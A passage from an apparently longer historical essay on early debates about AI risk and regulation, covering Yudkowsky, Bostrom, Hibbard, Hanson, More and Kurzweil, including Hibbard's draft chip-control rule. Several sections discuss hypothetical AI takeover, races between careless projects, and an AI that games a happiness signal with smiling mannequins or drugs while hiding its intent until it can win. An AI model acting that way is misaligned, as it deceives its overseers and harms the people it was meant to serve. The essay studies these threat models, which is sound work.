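The case against relinquishment hardly depends on the character of technology's opponents, because the problems of agreement and computing power remain whoever they are. The case against regulation depends more on such claims. Without the prediction that lawmakers would choose bad rules, Yudkowsky still had the problem of verification and the worry that fixing one theory in law would stop people from improving it. Those are reasons for a cautious, often revised law, but they do not show that having no law is better. His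 one argument from political principle, which takes up a single paragraph, was that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to fail as a way of running society.

### Selective support

His preferred policy was "to pick the technology you like, then try to accelerate it". This selective support helps from the first volunteer or donation, and helps more as more people join, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass one. The Singularity Institute was already following this policy by running its own Friendly AI project and urging other projects to adopt the idea.

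This was sensible advice for a charity with few members and little money, but Yudkowsky went further and argued that lobbying by other people would do harm.

Selective support also has a threshold. If the first superintelligence decides the future, extra money for a careful project helps only if that project finishes first, or if its ideas reach the one that does. A donation that moves it from fifth place to third may achieve nothing. Anyone can also use the same method. Supporters of military nanotechnology could accelerate the technology they liked, and under Yudkowsky's policy the only way to stop them was to be faster.

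### Ten projects but not a hundred

Yudkowsky estimated that programming Friendliness would take at most a tenth as long as programming the rest of the AI, so a rival that skipped this safety work would save at most about 9 per cent of the total programming time. He thought that differences in funding and talent would usually matter more than that, so careful projects could compete.

He then described a case in which they could not. With an enormous surplus of computing power, researchers could produce an AI by directed evolution, generating many programs, keeping the ones that perform best and repeating. They would no longer need to understand what they were making. Friendliness would be harder with this method and would become the largest part of the programmers' work. "If one project 'cheated,'" he wrote, it "would succeed ahead of the others." Humanity might survive if there were ten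 leading projects, "but not a hundred."

He did not explain the numbers, but they matter because the chance that at least one project cheats rises with the number of projects, even if each project is just as trustworthy. If each independently has a 2 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, with ten projects and about 87 per cent with a hundred.

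This is a structural risk, and Yudkowsky saw it clearly in 2001. He also saw a milder form of it in what he called a controlled ascent, where programmers slow a takeoff to check the AI's goals. The smaller a project's lead over its rivals, the less time it could spend on this. So the fifth step of the chain is wrong if it means he overlooked competition between AI projects.

For the case with too much computing power, Yudkowsky wrote that "one would simply have to hope" that all the competent projects cared about Friendliness. He did not discuss using licences to keep the number of projects at ten, although his own figures suggest that such a limit could decide whether humanity survived. A surplus of computing power that large might let any good hacker build an AI, which would make licences useless. In that case, governments would need to act before the surplus arrived, which is a reason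 to discuss the law early.

The danger from competition therefore depends on how much of a project's effort Friendliness takes. If it takes a tenth, as Yudkowsky estimated, competition is a minor problem until computers become extremely powerful. If it takes half, a careless project can finish in half the time, and the race is a main source of danger from the start. Yudkowsky presented his figure as a prediction of his theory and had not built anything that could test it. The estimate was optimistic about a programming task, not about the benefits of technology in general.

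### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Nick Bostrom was also a transhumanist who expected superintelligence and took its goals seriously. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, and included a version of the example in which a machine turns the solar system into a calculator. Bostrom had discussed the paper with Joy, and agreed with Yudkowsky that a complete ban on a profitable technology would probably fail.

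Bostrom's alternative was differential technological development, which means trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, for example, he wanted faster work on vaccines and sensors and slower work on biological weapons. Selective support speeds up beneficial technologies but does not slow dangerous ones.

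He was ready to use extensive state power for the other half. He imagined that a laboratory had built the first general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, that anyone with one could make replicators capable of destroying the biosphere, and that no defence yet existed. In that case, he wanted governments to temporarily restrict the use of assemblers and monitor compliance. If a country refused to join, the others should try persuasion, then threats, and finally a pre-emptive attack, using no more force than necessary and perhaps compensating its people afterwards. He also wanted better surveillance technology, partly because it would make regulations easier to enforce.

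Yet Bostrom did not want to slow superintelligence. He wrote that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. This was essentially Yudkowsky's argument for which technology should come first. Someone could therefore reach Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI without sharing his distrust of regulation. Bostrom's example also shows that a transhumanist who worried about an AI's goals did not have to set politics aside.

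His first reason for not slowing down is weak, because having to face a danger eventually does not mean we should face it soon. A patient who needs an operation, for example, may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. The second reason is stronger, but only if nanotechnology would otherwise arrive early enough to matter.

### Ten million years of delay

A year later, Bostrom (2003) worked out in *Astronomical Waste* how much delay would be worth accepting in return for safety. He began with assumptions as optimistic as any Extropian's. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. On these figures,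 every second of delay in colonising it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if only biological humans can live there, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should favour caution over speed, even though delaying space colonisation would forgo a vast number of lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only the beginning of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

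A simple model reproduces his figure. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives to colonise space, *T* the number of years for which it could flourish there, and *v* the value of each year. The expected value of the future is *p* × *v* × *T*. Now suppose that a delay of *d* years raises the probability of survival by one percentage point. The delay is worthwhile if

(*p* + 0.01) × *v* × (*T* − *d*) > *p* × *v* × *T*,

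which simplifies to

*d* < 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is a billion years and the delay raises the chance of survival from 99 to 100 per cent, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 50 to 51 per cent, the limit is about 19.6 million years. With a starting chance of 50 per cent, a one-year delay would need to raise the chance of survival by only about one in two billion to be worthwhile.

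The result does not depend on *v*, the value of each year. Greater benefits increase the loss from delay and the loss from extinction by the same proportion, so someone who expects the future to be a thousand times better than Bostrom did has no more reason to hurry than he had. Someone who expects the future to last longer has reason to be even more patient. Belief that technology will do immense good can therefore support restricting it, contrary to the step in the causal chain from optimism to the losses caused by restriction.

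Bostrom's calculation removes impatience as a reason to oppose limits on AI, but it does not show that limits would reduce the risk. If Yudkowsky was right that delay would leave AI to less careful people, the same calculation would count heavily against delay.

The answer changes if only people who already exist, or will exist anyway, count. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone with this view should care more about speed, since people now alive must survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantifies this idea. Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would increase this to 1,400 by preventing ageing. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk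 below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom added the option of waiting while safety research reduced the risk, the best delay was often a few years, and longer when the initial risk was high and research made slow progress. Bostrom also stressed that the paper leaves out future generations, whose interests had determined his conclusion in 2003.

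In 2000, Yudkowsky had given daily deaths as a reason to hurry, but in chapter 6 he argued only that restrictions on AI would fail or would put it in worse hands. He did not argue there that people would miss its benefits, and he mentioned neither the daily deaths nor the cures that a delay might postpone.

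## The 2003 dispute over who would set the goals

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed with Yudkowsky that the safety of a superintelligence would depend on its values. But he thought Yudkowsky had neglected the question of who would choose them. In May 2003 they argued about this for three weeks on SL4 and a second email list for AI researchers, and came back to it in 2005 and 2006.

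Hibbard was hopeful about the technology. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) predicted that humans would build such machines and proposed making "unconditional love for all humans" their basic emotion. Yudkowsky later reprinted the passage containing this proposal in *Magical Categories*. Under Hibbard's plan, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that skill into more intelligent machines, which would try to increase the happiness they detected. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that it would be "shameful" to ban the new technologies completely, because they could give everyone a much better life. So a person could be hopeful about AI, describe its danger as a matter of goals, and still put politics first.

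### Five-billion-dollar computers

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) responded to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Hibbard began with the passage in which Yudkowsky relied on the brightest researchers to handle the problem of Friendliness. He replied that these researchers would have the important ideas but would not make the decisions. Wealthy organisations would read their papers, hire them or buy their work. Governments might seize it, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

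The most powerful AIs would therefore run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make governments prevent this. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it, much as other agencies do for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

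He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so a company could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete, but said he had never meant the guidelines to make programmers do something against their will. He thought it would be hard enough to get Friendly AI from people who wanted to build it, and that nobody could force it on someone who was opposed.

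### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky answered the critique the next day. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that a builder who gave an AI the goal of profit would understand the problem too poorly to control the machine, and would kill everybody, himself included, instead of ruling the world. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore, in his view, "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

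Yudkowsky argued, however, that anyone who did learn how to give an AI whatever values they chose would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly. He did not want those values fixed. American women and black Americans had won the vote only in the previous century or so, he pointed out, and people of the future would probably regard his own generation as barbarians too. A Friendly AI would have to be capable of moral improvement, as a civilisation is. If its builders committed to that standard, voters would have no conflict of interest left to settle.

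Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics came from a different picture of AI, and he listed six assumptions behind it, all of which he rejected. Hibbard denied holding some of them as Yudkowsky had stated them.

| Assumption attributed to Hibbard | What it concerns | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | Control of the machine | He had never said "short-term" |
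| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Takeoff | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of them |
| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI, only gradual progress by everyone | Takeoff | He had written about how AIs would evolve and need training |
| Anyone can make an AI do anything, and AI morality is an easy problem | Control of the machine | He had never said it was easy |
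| Government workers can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe | Government | They already do this for nuclear reactors, though AI will not be simple |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and the public's stake in them outweighs the builders' greater competence | Government | An AI built for profit or military victory will affect people very differently from one built for everybody |

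Most of this list is about machines. Yudkowsky even conceded that if powerful organisations owned programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". Such programs were "not the kind of AI I worry about". This is good evidence that the hard takeoff, rather than a general dislike of regulation, led him to set politics aside.

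Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, also thought the speed of the takeoff was the main point of disagreement. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff and did not find that reassuring. Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because a machine would need experience to learn good judgement, as a human does. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the public had no time to react.

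He also thought that regulating the AI research of 2003 would do more harm than good, and that governments should wait until some project achieved a breakthrough. A weak point in his plan was that if the breakthrough itself started the takeoff, regulation would come too late. Governments can pass laws before a breakthrough, so the possibility of a fast takeoff is also a reason to regulate early.

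### Hibbard's draft rule

On 26 May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough for a government to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said every advocate of AI regulation had so far failed this challenge.

Hibbard replied three days later, first warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. His rule applied to any machine that learned, meaning that its responses changed over time, and that could perform at least *N* operations a second. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, 25 times the speed of the large computing facility he gave as an example. The rule required human happiness to be such a machine's only initial reinforcement value. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions, receives a score for the results, and learns to raise its future scores. The reinforcement value is what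 the score measures. A second program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would measure happiness from people's expressions, voices and body language.

Weather models would mostly be exempt, because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions. Courts would settle disputes.

Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project on the model of the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the threshold. It could include several competing designs, and its huge budget would attract talented people away from illegal projects. Under the looser one, other projects could get licences, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the innovator, the opposite of what More's Proactionary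 Principle would soon require.

He proposed controlling chips to find illegal projects. "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't," he wrote. The controls would cover chips faster than *N*/*M*, with *M* set at 1,000 or 10,000, for a limit of 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations a second. Anyone using slower, uncontrolled chips would need at least *M* of them to reach the threshold. Faster chips could contain a device that detected when they were working together in a large cluster and stopped them unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Governments could also restrict sales of these chips to inspected computing centres. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and some of them would quarrel. Treaties would ban the military use of learning machines above the threshold, and an international body like the one for nuclear energy would coordinate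 inspections.

Hibbard listed several developments that could defeat the scheme. For instance, a new kind of computer might let anyone with $100 million reach 10³⁰ operations a second, or an AI project might achieve human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹, a ten-thousandth of his threshold. He expected chip technology to reach its limit at about 10¹² operations a second, but the best gaming graphics cards now manage roughly 10¹⁴, so ten would reach the threshold. A regulator would have had to keep such cards off the open market, a considerable loss to everyone who wanted one for other purposes.

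Still, he had met the challenge's requirement for detail. His inspectors would count chips, measure speeds and check what a machine's score measured. They would not have to judge whether the programmers were honest with themselves, a judgment Yudkowsky had thought impossible in 2001.

### Quintillions of mannequins

Yudkowsky criticized the content of the rule, not its enforcement. He replied that an AI that valued signs of happiness could satisfy its goal by drugging people into euphoria or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

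While such an AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work as Hibbard hoped. Once it could rearrange matter as it liked, people would become an inefficient way to make smiles. If a smiling mannequin weighed a microgram, the matter in one 70-kilogram person would make 70 billion of them. The AI would not reveal its intentions by attacking before it expected to win. Yudkowsky called this "a nice, invisible, silent kill".

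Hibbard answered that no intelligent machine would be so stupid. He compared it to a baby, which first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth and milk but comes to value much more about her as it learns about the world. An AI would learn that human happiness goes with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and would try to provide them. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but that it had never occurred to him to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

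Three years later, Hibbard (2006) put the objection more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk*, after Yudkowsky had used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure in a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hibbard accused him of contradicting himself by imagining an AI that was clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied that being able to tell two things apart is different from sorting them the way someone else wants. He imagined training an AI on 15 pictures, with three human smiles labeled as good examples and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labeled as bad ones. The AI later encounters 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. It can easily distinguish a smiley face from a human face. But "count only smiling humans" and "count anything shaped like a smile" both fit the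 original labels, because the training pictures contained no smiley faces. The new items can be sorted into good and bad in 262,144 ways, and the 15 labels do not logically rule out any of them. The AI needs some further basis for choosing the sorting its programmers had in mind, and more computing power will not provide it.

By then Hibbard had changed his design so that the AI would keep learning to recognise happiness, guided by human agreement. Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same flaw, since the AI could fill the world with tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

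Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. An AI whose score depends only on smiles can understand that people would hate to be replaced by dolls without caring about it. Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he acknowledged that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, which he now called moot, but the error he admitted is close to the euphoric-drug problem he had dismissed in 2003.

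A specification failure had therefore become a serious argument against a law. If one company adopts a fatal design, others may avoid it, but a law requiring that design makes every company adopt it. Hibbard's rule was the kind of confident, mistaken regulation that Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001.

The argument is much weaker against regulation in general. Hibbard's chip controls, inspectors and treaties did not depend on the clause about happiness. A government could have used them to enforce a different safety standard, or to limit the size of learning machines without any theory of Friendliness. Without any law, a company that agreed with Hibbard could still have built his machine. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if he were inclined to pass regulations, which he was not, he would prohibit Hibbard's design because it was "invariably fatal". If he was right about the design, that specific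 regulation would have made the Singularity safer. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

The two men also agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, Hibbard because he feared their owners, and Yudkowsky because he feared that people who did not understand intelligence could produce it by brute force with enough computing power. A limit on large computers would have addressed both fears, but Yudkowsky did not discuss that part of the proposal in his reply to the rule.

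The 2006 exchange was almost entirely about smiley faces. Yudkowsky mentioned politics only to remark that Hibbard seemed to regard Friendly AI as "a relatively easy theoretical problem". He said he chose Hibbard's column because the book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, and he preferred a journal article to hasty emails. His choice preserved the technical half of the dispute in a book and left the political half on mailing lists. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay, dates the whole debate from 2006 and describes the smiley faces as its theme.

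### Being able to and wanting to

Yudkowsky's reply of 10 May depends on the claim that someone able to give an AI any values would choose fair ones, even though they could also choose selfish ones. He offered two reasons to expect this.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that the skill itself would improve people. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of learning it would use it for "something so small and mean". This is a hope about character, and scientists who understood their work very well have built terrible weapons for terrible governments. It also does not address Hibbard's expectation that the skilled researcher and the person giving orders would be different people. Hibbard claimed that researchers would sell their work or lose it to the government. Yudkowsky replied that he was "not for sale at any price" and that he could control only his own choices. His reply was honest,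 but we can't infer from it what anyone else would do.

His other reason was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who deeply understood the dilemma could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation, and that nobody could build a Friendly AI without that understanding. People do often cooperate when they will meet again or can check each other's promises. But the hard takeoff that made law look useless to Yudkowsky also makes betrayal more tempting, because the builder of the first superintelligence need not fear that a betrayed partner will retaliate later.

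The remark about suicide does not close the gap either. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the AI does what its builder intends, and that otherwise everyone dies. Let *F* be the value to the builder of a future under fair goals, and *S* the value of one under selfish goals, with death worth zero. The builder will prefer selfish goals if

*q* × *S* > *q* × *F*.

Because *q*, the chance of success, appears on both sides, it cancels out unless it is zero. A small chance of success makes the whole project foolish, but it gives a builder who goes ahead no reason to be fair. If the struggle for control also makes the project more dangerous, the two probabilities differ, and that might deter some people. But someone who valued ruling the world three times as much as a fair share of it would accept a drop in the chance of success from 60 per cent to anything above 20 per cent.

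Yudkowsky could have made a better case by arguing that *S* is hardly larger than *F*. His 2001 sketch gave each person a six-billionth of the Solar System, which could provide nearly everything most people want. Someone who wants comfort or a long life would therefore gain almost nothing by cheating. Someone who wants power over other people would still have a motive to cheat, because no fair settlement can give them that.

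### Dennis and the terrorists

A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky advised AI builders to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over an AI's starting design. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be no worse for humanity than tiny smiley faces. He worried more about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, because they would probably build an AI first. He thought people preferred to shout about politics because they evolved in small tribes, where shouting got results.

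Yudkowsky then supposed that the terrorists were exceptionally careful and had solved the technical problem. They fear that a mistake of their own could spoil the future of Islam, so they ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that he could accept and that would correct his deepest errors, and then they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him not to trust his present opinions, to ask what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the question.

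A second character, Dennis, believes he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky answered that he would delete people's names from any advice they gave him, so that nobody could recommend handing the world to themselves.

This is a good way for conscientious people to test whether a design is fair, but the characters who pass already want to be fair. Yudkowsky recognised the problem. He asked whether AI projects would have anything to fight over without those run by people like Dennis or by people who never doubted their own morals, and he wrote, "I honestly don't know". In 2003 he had said flatly that they would have nothing to fight over. He had also claimed in 2003 that anyone who deeply understood the Prisoner's Dilemma could find a way to cooperate, but in 2004 he said the person who could always do so was "a determined altruist".

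He did not say who would remove the other projects. He expected most of them to fail at the technical problem, but by his own account such a failure could kill everyone.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed the new theory as an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he thought it still ignored politics before the Singularity. If people stayed out of politics, they could presumably only help the Singularity Institute to build the first AI. He thought the institute had little chance against Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it won, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they carried on. He said this had happened to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, who tried to patent an encryption device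 in 1977.

Hibbard also asked what would happen if the institute's AI found that humanity's wishes did not agree. Even if the attempt stopped safely, as Yudkowsky intended, other AI projects would continue, and Hibbard doubted that the institute could then persuade voters to ban them, because voters would be enjoying the benefits of increasingly intelligent machines.

In May 2006 Hibbard sent the organisers of the Singularity Summit a question for Yudkowsky, and complained that nobody at the conference was going to speak for regulation. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build the first AI and take over the world "before governments have time to react" and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without government action.

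In 2001, Yudkowsky had proposed persuading the other projects. Persuasion may work on a researcher who has made a technical mistake and does not want to die. It is less likely to work on the builders Hibbard was asking about, such as a company or a military that understands the theory and wants an AI to serve its own interests.

### Five months after the technophilia broke

Yudkowsky dates the end of his technophilia to late 2002, about five months before Hibbard's critique. His messages of May 2003 fit that date. In 2001 he had expected Friendliness to be a small part of the work, but now he wrote that finding a working design was "very hard" and that it was "alarming" not to have a full specification yet. He had already lost his confidence that the future would turn out well, so that confidence cannot explain why he dismissed Hibbard's proposals.

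Losing it even seems to have given Yudkowsky another argument against regulation, based on the lesson he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that nature can kill well-meaning people. On 29 May 2003, he wrote that people who spoke for the voters did not have "enough humility, in the face of Nature," to survive the Singularity. He added that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

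Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. His comparison is a useful reminder that a low opinion of legislatures need not be libertarian, since a small group of any politics may come to believe that it alone understands what is about to happen.

But Yudkowsky had only just learned this humility himself, after years of thinking about little else, and he believed most AI builders still lacked it. He was more patient with them than with legislators, as he had been in 2001.

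The technical argument was enough to reject a law that made happiness an AI's only goal, but not limits on the largest computers. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, those computers let people build an AI without understanding it. To reject the limits, he also had to believe that governments would make matters worse, which he had believed since before he feared AI.

Hibbard also kept to his side of the argument, though he became a research associate of Yudkowsky's institute in December 2012 and the institute gave him a prize for a paper on AI safety. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a 2016 entry in his list of writings, he said he had long thought the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

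## Optimists who saw other dangers, and others who saw the same one

Hibbard was hopeful about superintelligent machines but still put politics first. If optimism about technology produced the goal-specification framing, he would be an exception, since most optimists would see the danger in a machine's goals and people without their optimism would see it elsewhere. Five other optimists and three scientists from outside the transhumanist movement said enough about advanced AI to test this.

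### One system or many

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky came out of the same mailing list, and both expected machines to transform the world. In late 2008 they argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else, a leap they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually useful for improving one another and keeps its main improvements secret. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

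The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs should do better alone.

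Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. A computer mouse does little for the intelligence of the person who invented it, whereas an AI that writes a better AI benefits immediately.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose two projects have abilities of 1.1 and 1. If both grow by the same percentage each month, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead for ever. But if the growth rate itself rises in proportion to ability, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*², then ability at time *t* is

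*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ ÷ (1 − *x*₀*t*).

The leader's ability becomes infinite at *t* = 1 ÷ 1.1, when the rival's has reached only 11. Real machines would hit physical limits first, but a small lead could become decisive before they did. If the rival can copy the leader's improvements, the gap may never widen.

Hanson listed the conditions that widen or narrow such gaps, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The best firm gets further ahead when past wins help it win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Firms stay closer together when they buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. He noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, which he took as a good sign.

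Yudkowsky first objected that Hanson's wording made an AI "unfriendly" simply for dominating its competitors, when a mind could be more powerful than any other and still leave people alone. After Hanson changed the wording, Yudkowsky agreed that all these conditions help determine how much, and how soon, anyone needs to worry about Friendliness. He added more conditions, including binding agreements to share the proceeds and an outside authority that limits power or market share, but listed those among the things other people tended to focus on.

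By Yudkowsky's own account, the importance of an AI's goals therefore depended on a forecast about competition. He conceded this to an opponent who shared his background, which makes it unusually good evidence for the technical explanation of his framing.

Speed was a secondary part of the forecast. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a takeoff could easily be over before humans had time to react. A processor performing two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, which he considered a narrow range on the scale of what a computer might need for a task. But he added that his core argument would survive a takeoff lasting two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project might keep its secret that long.

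Hanson also expected very fast change. In an article for *IEEE Spectrum* that year, he suggested that machine intelligence might let the world economy double in weeks or months, instead of about every 15 years. But he expected many people and firms to share in the growth, so he worried less about a single machine's goals than about people trying to build one to take over the world. Even if its builders meant to consider everyone's wishes, he told Yudkowsky, many people would see the attempt "as an act of war against them".

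In a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that people should care more about whether robots and humans obey the same laws than about whether robots share human values. His argument holds only while robots need the law to protect them from one another. A single AI that could defeat all the others would not need that protection, so the disagreement about takeoff had to be settled first. One reader of the debate did not believe in a hard takeoff, but wrote that anyone who did should consider Yudkowsky's intentions correct.

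### Max More's brakes

Max More has doubted since the 1990s that human-level AI would lead straight to a superintelligence. He argued that economic, social, organisational and psychological obstacles would turn the expected explosion into a surge. He continued this theme in June 2025 with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, an essay in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In a post that August, he asked whether to expect an "IE", presumably an intelligence explosion, and whether people could avoid one. More, who founded the Extropians, was thus willing at least to discuss avoiding the event that Yudkowsky had once wanted to speed up.

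More still objects to stopping AI. David Wood, a fellow transhumanist, complained in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More's 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* implied that humanity must either stop advanced AI out of fear or hurry to get its benefits. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More argued in an online debate with Yudkowsky in January 2026 that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, adds that he feared the "global authoritarian regime" that a ban might require. The political danger he sees comes from the ban rather than from AI, as the second step of the causal chain would lead one to expect.

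However, More did not describe AI danger as a design fault. He asked why several AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, should all turn against humans, and why none of them would compromise or settle for a good enough result. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand aims, none of them friendly to people, would treat people much as an AI with one aim would. This is a good answer to those who hope that a complicated mind must be gentle. It is a weaker argument that several AIs would fail to keep one another in check, though they might succeed and still exclude humans from their agreements.

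Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and another old Extropian, took a third view in the same debate. He said he had come close to making a biological weapon with a language model's help, and he considered malicious users a more concrete near-term danger than superintelligence. He hoped several layers of imperfect safeguards would be enough. Stellar Moments also quotes Yudkowsky saying that the speakers differed in their predictions, not their values. Yudkowsky had an interest in saying so, but nothing the others said contradicts it.

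### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil was probably the best-known optimist. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. It described Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI respectfully, but Kurzweil expected safety to come from AI growing out of many projects and becoming part of people's bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He wanted an open market in which customers accepted or rejected each small advance.

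Kurzweil also denied that any "purely technical strategy" could protect people from a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way round measures designed by a lesser one. This should surprise anyone who believes the fourth step of the chain, since he disliked government control and thought technology would be wonderful. Yet he put his hopes in society's values, which he thought the machines would inherit, rather than in a better design.

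Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, argued that those values would at first be those of the wealthy and powerful. He also pointed out that Kurzweil was inconsistent in accepting secrecy for a dangerous virus while recommending an open market for AI. That October, Kurzweil had written a newspaper article with Bill Joy opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil's objection to restriction evidently depended on the technology, since he believed an AI could merge with its users and adopt their values, which a virus cannot do.

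### Goertzel's fast takeoff

Ben Goertzel, who had argued with Yudkowsky and Hibbard on SL4, shared more of the Singularity Institute's beliefs than almost any other critic, and for a time he held the title of its director of research. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, January 2012) lists the views he shared with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute. Both thought that involuntary death was bad and avoidable, that people could improve themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity was on a risky course.

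They disagreed about what Goertzel called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably kill everybody. He attacked it in a 2010 essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished. He reconstructed the argument much as Yudkowsky had made it in 2001, but with the added premise that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.

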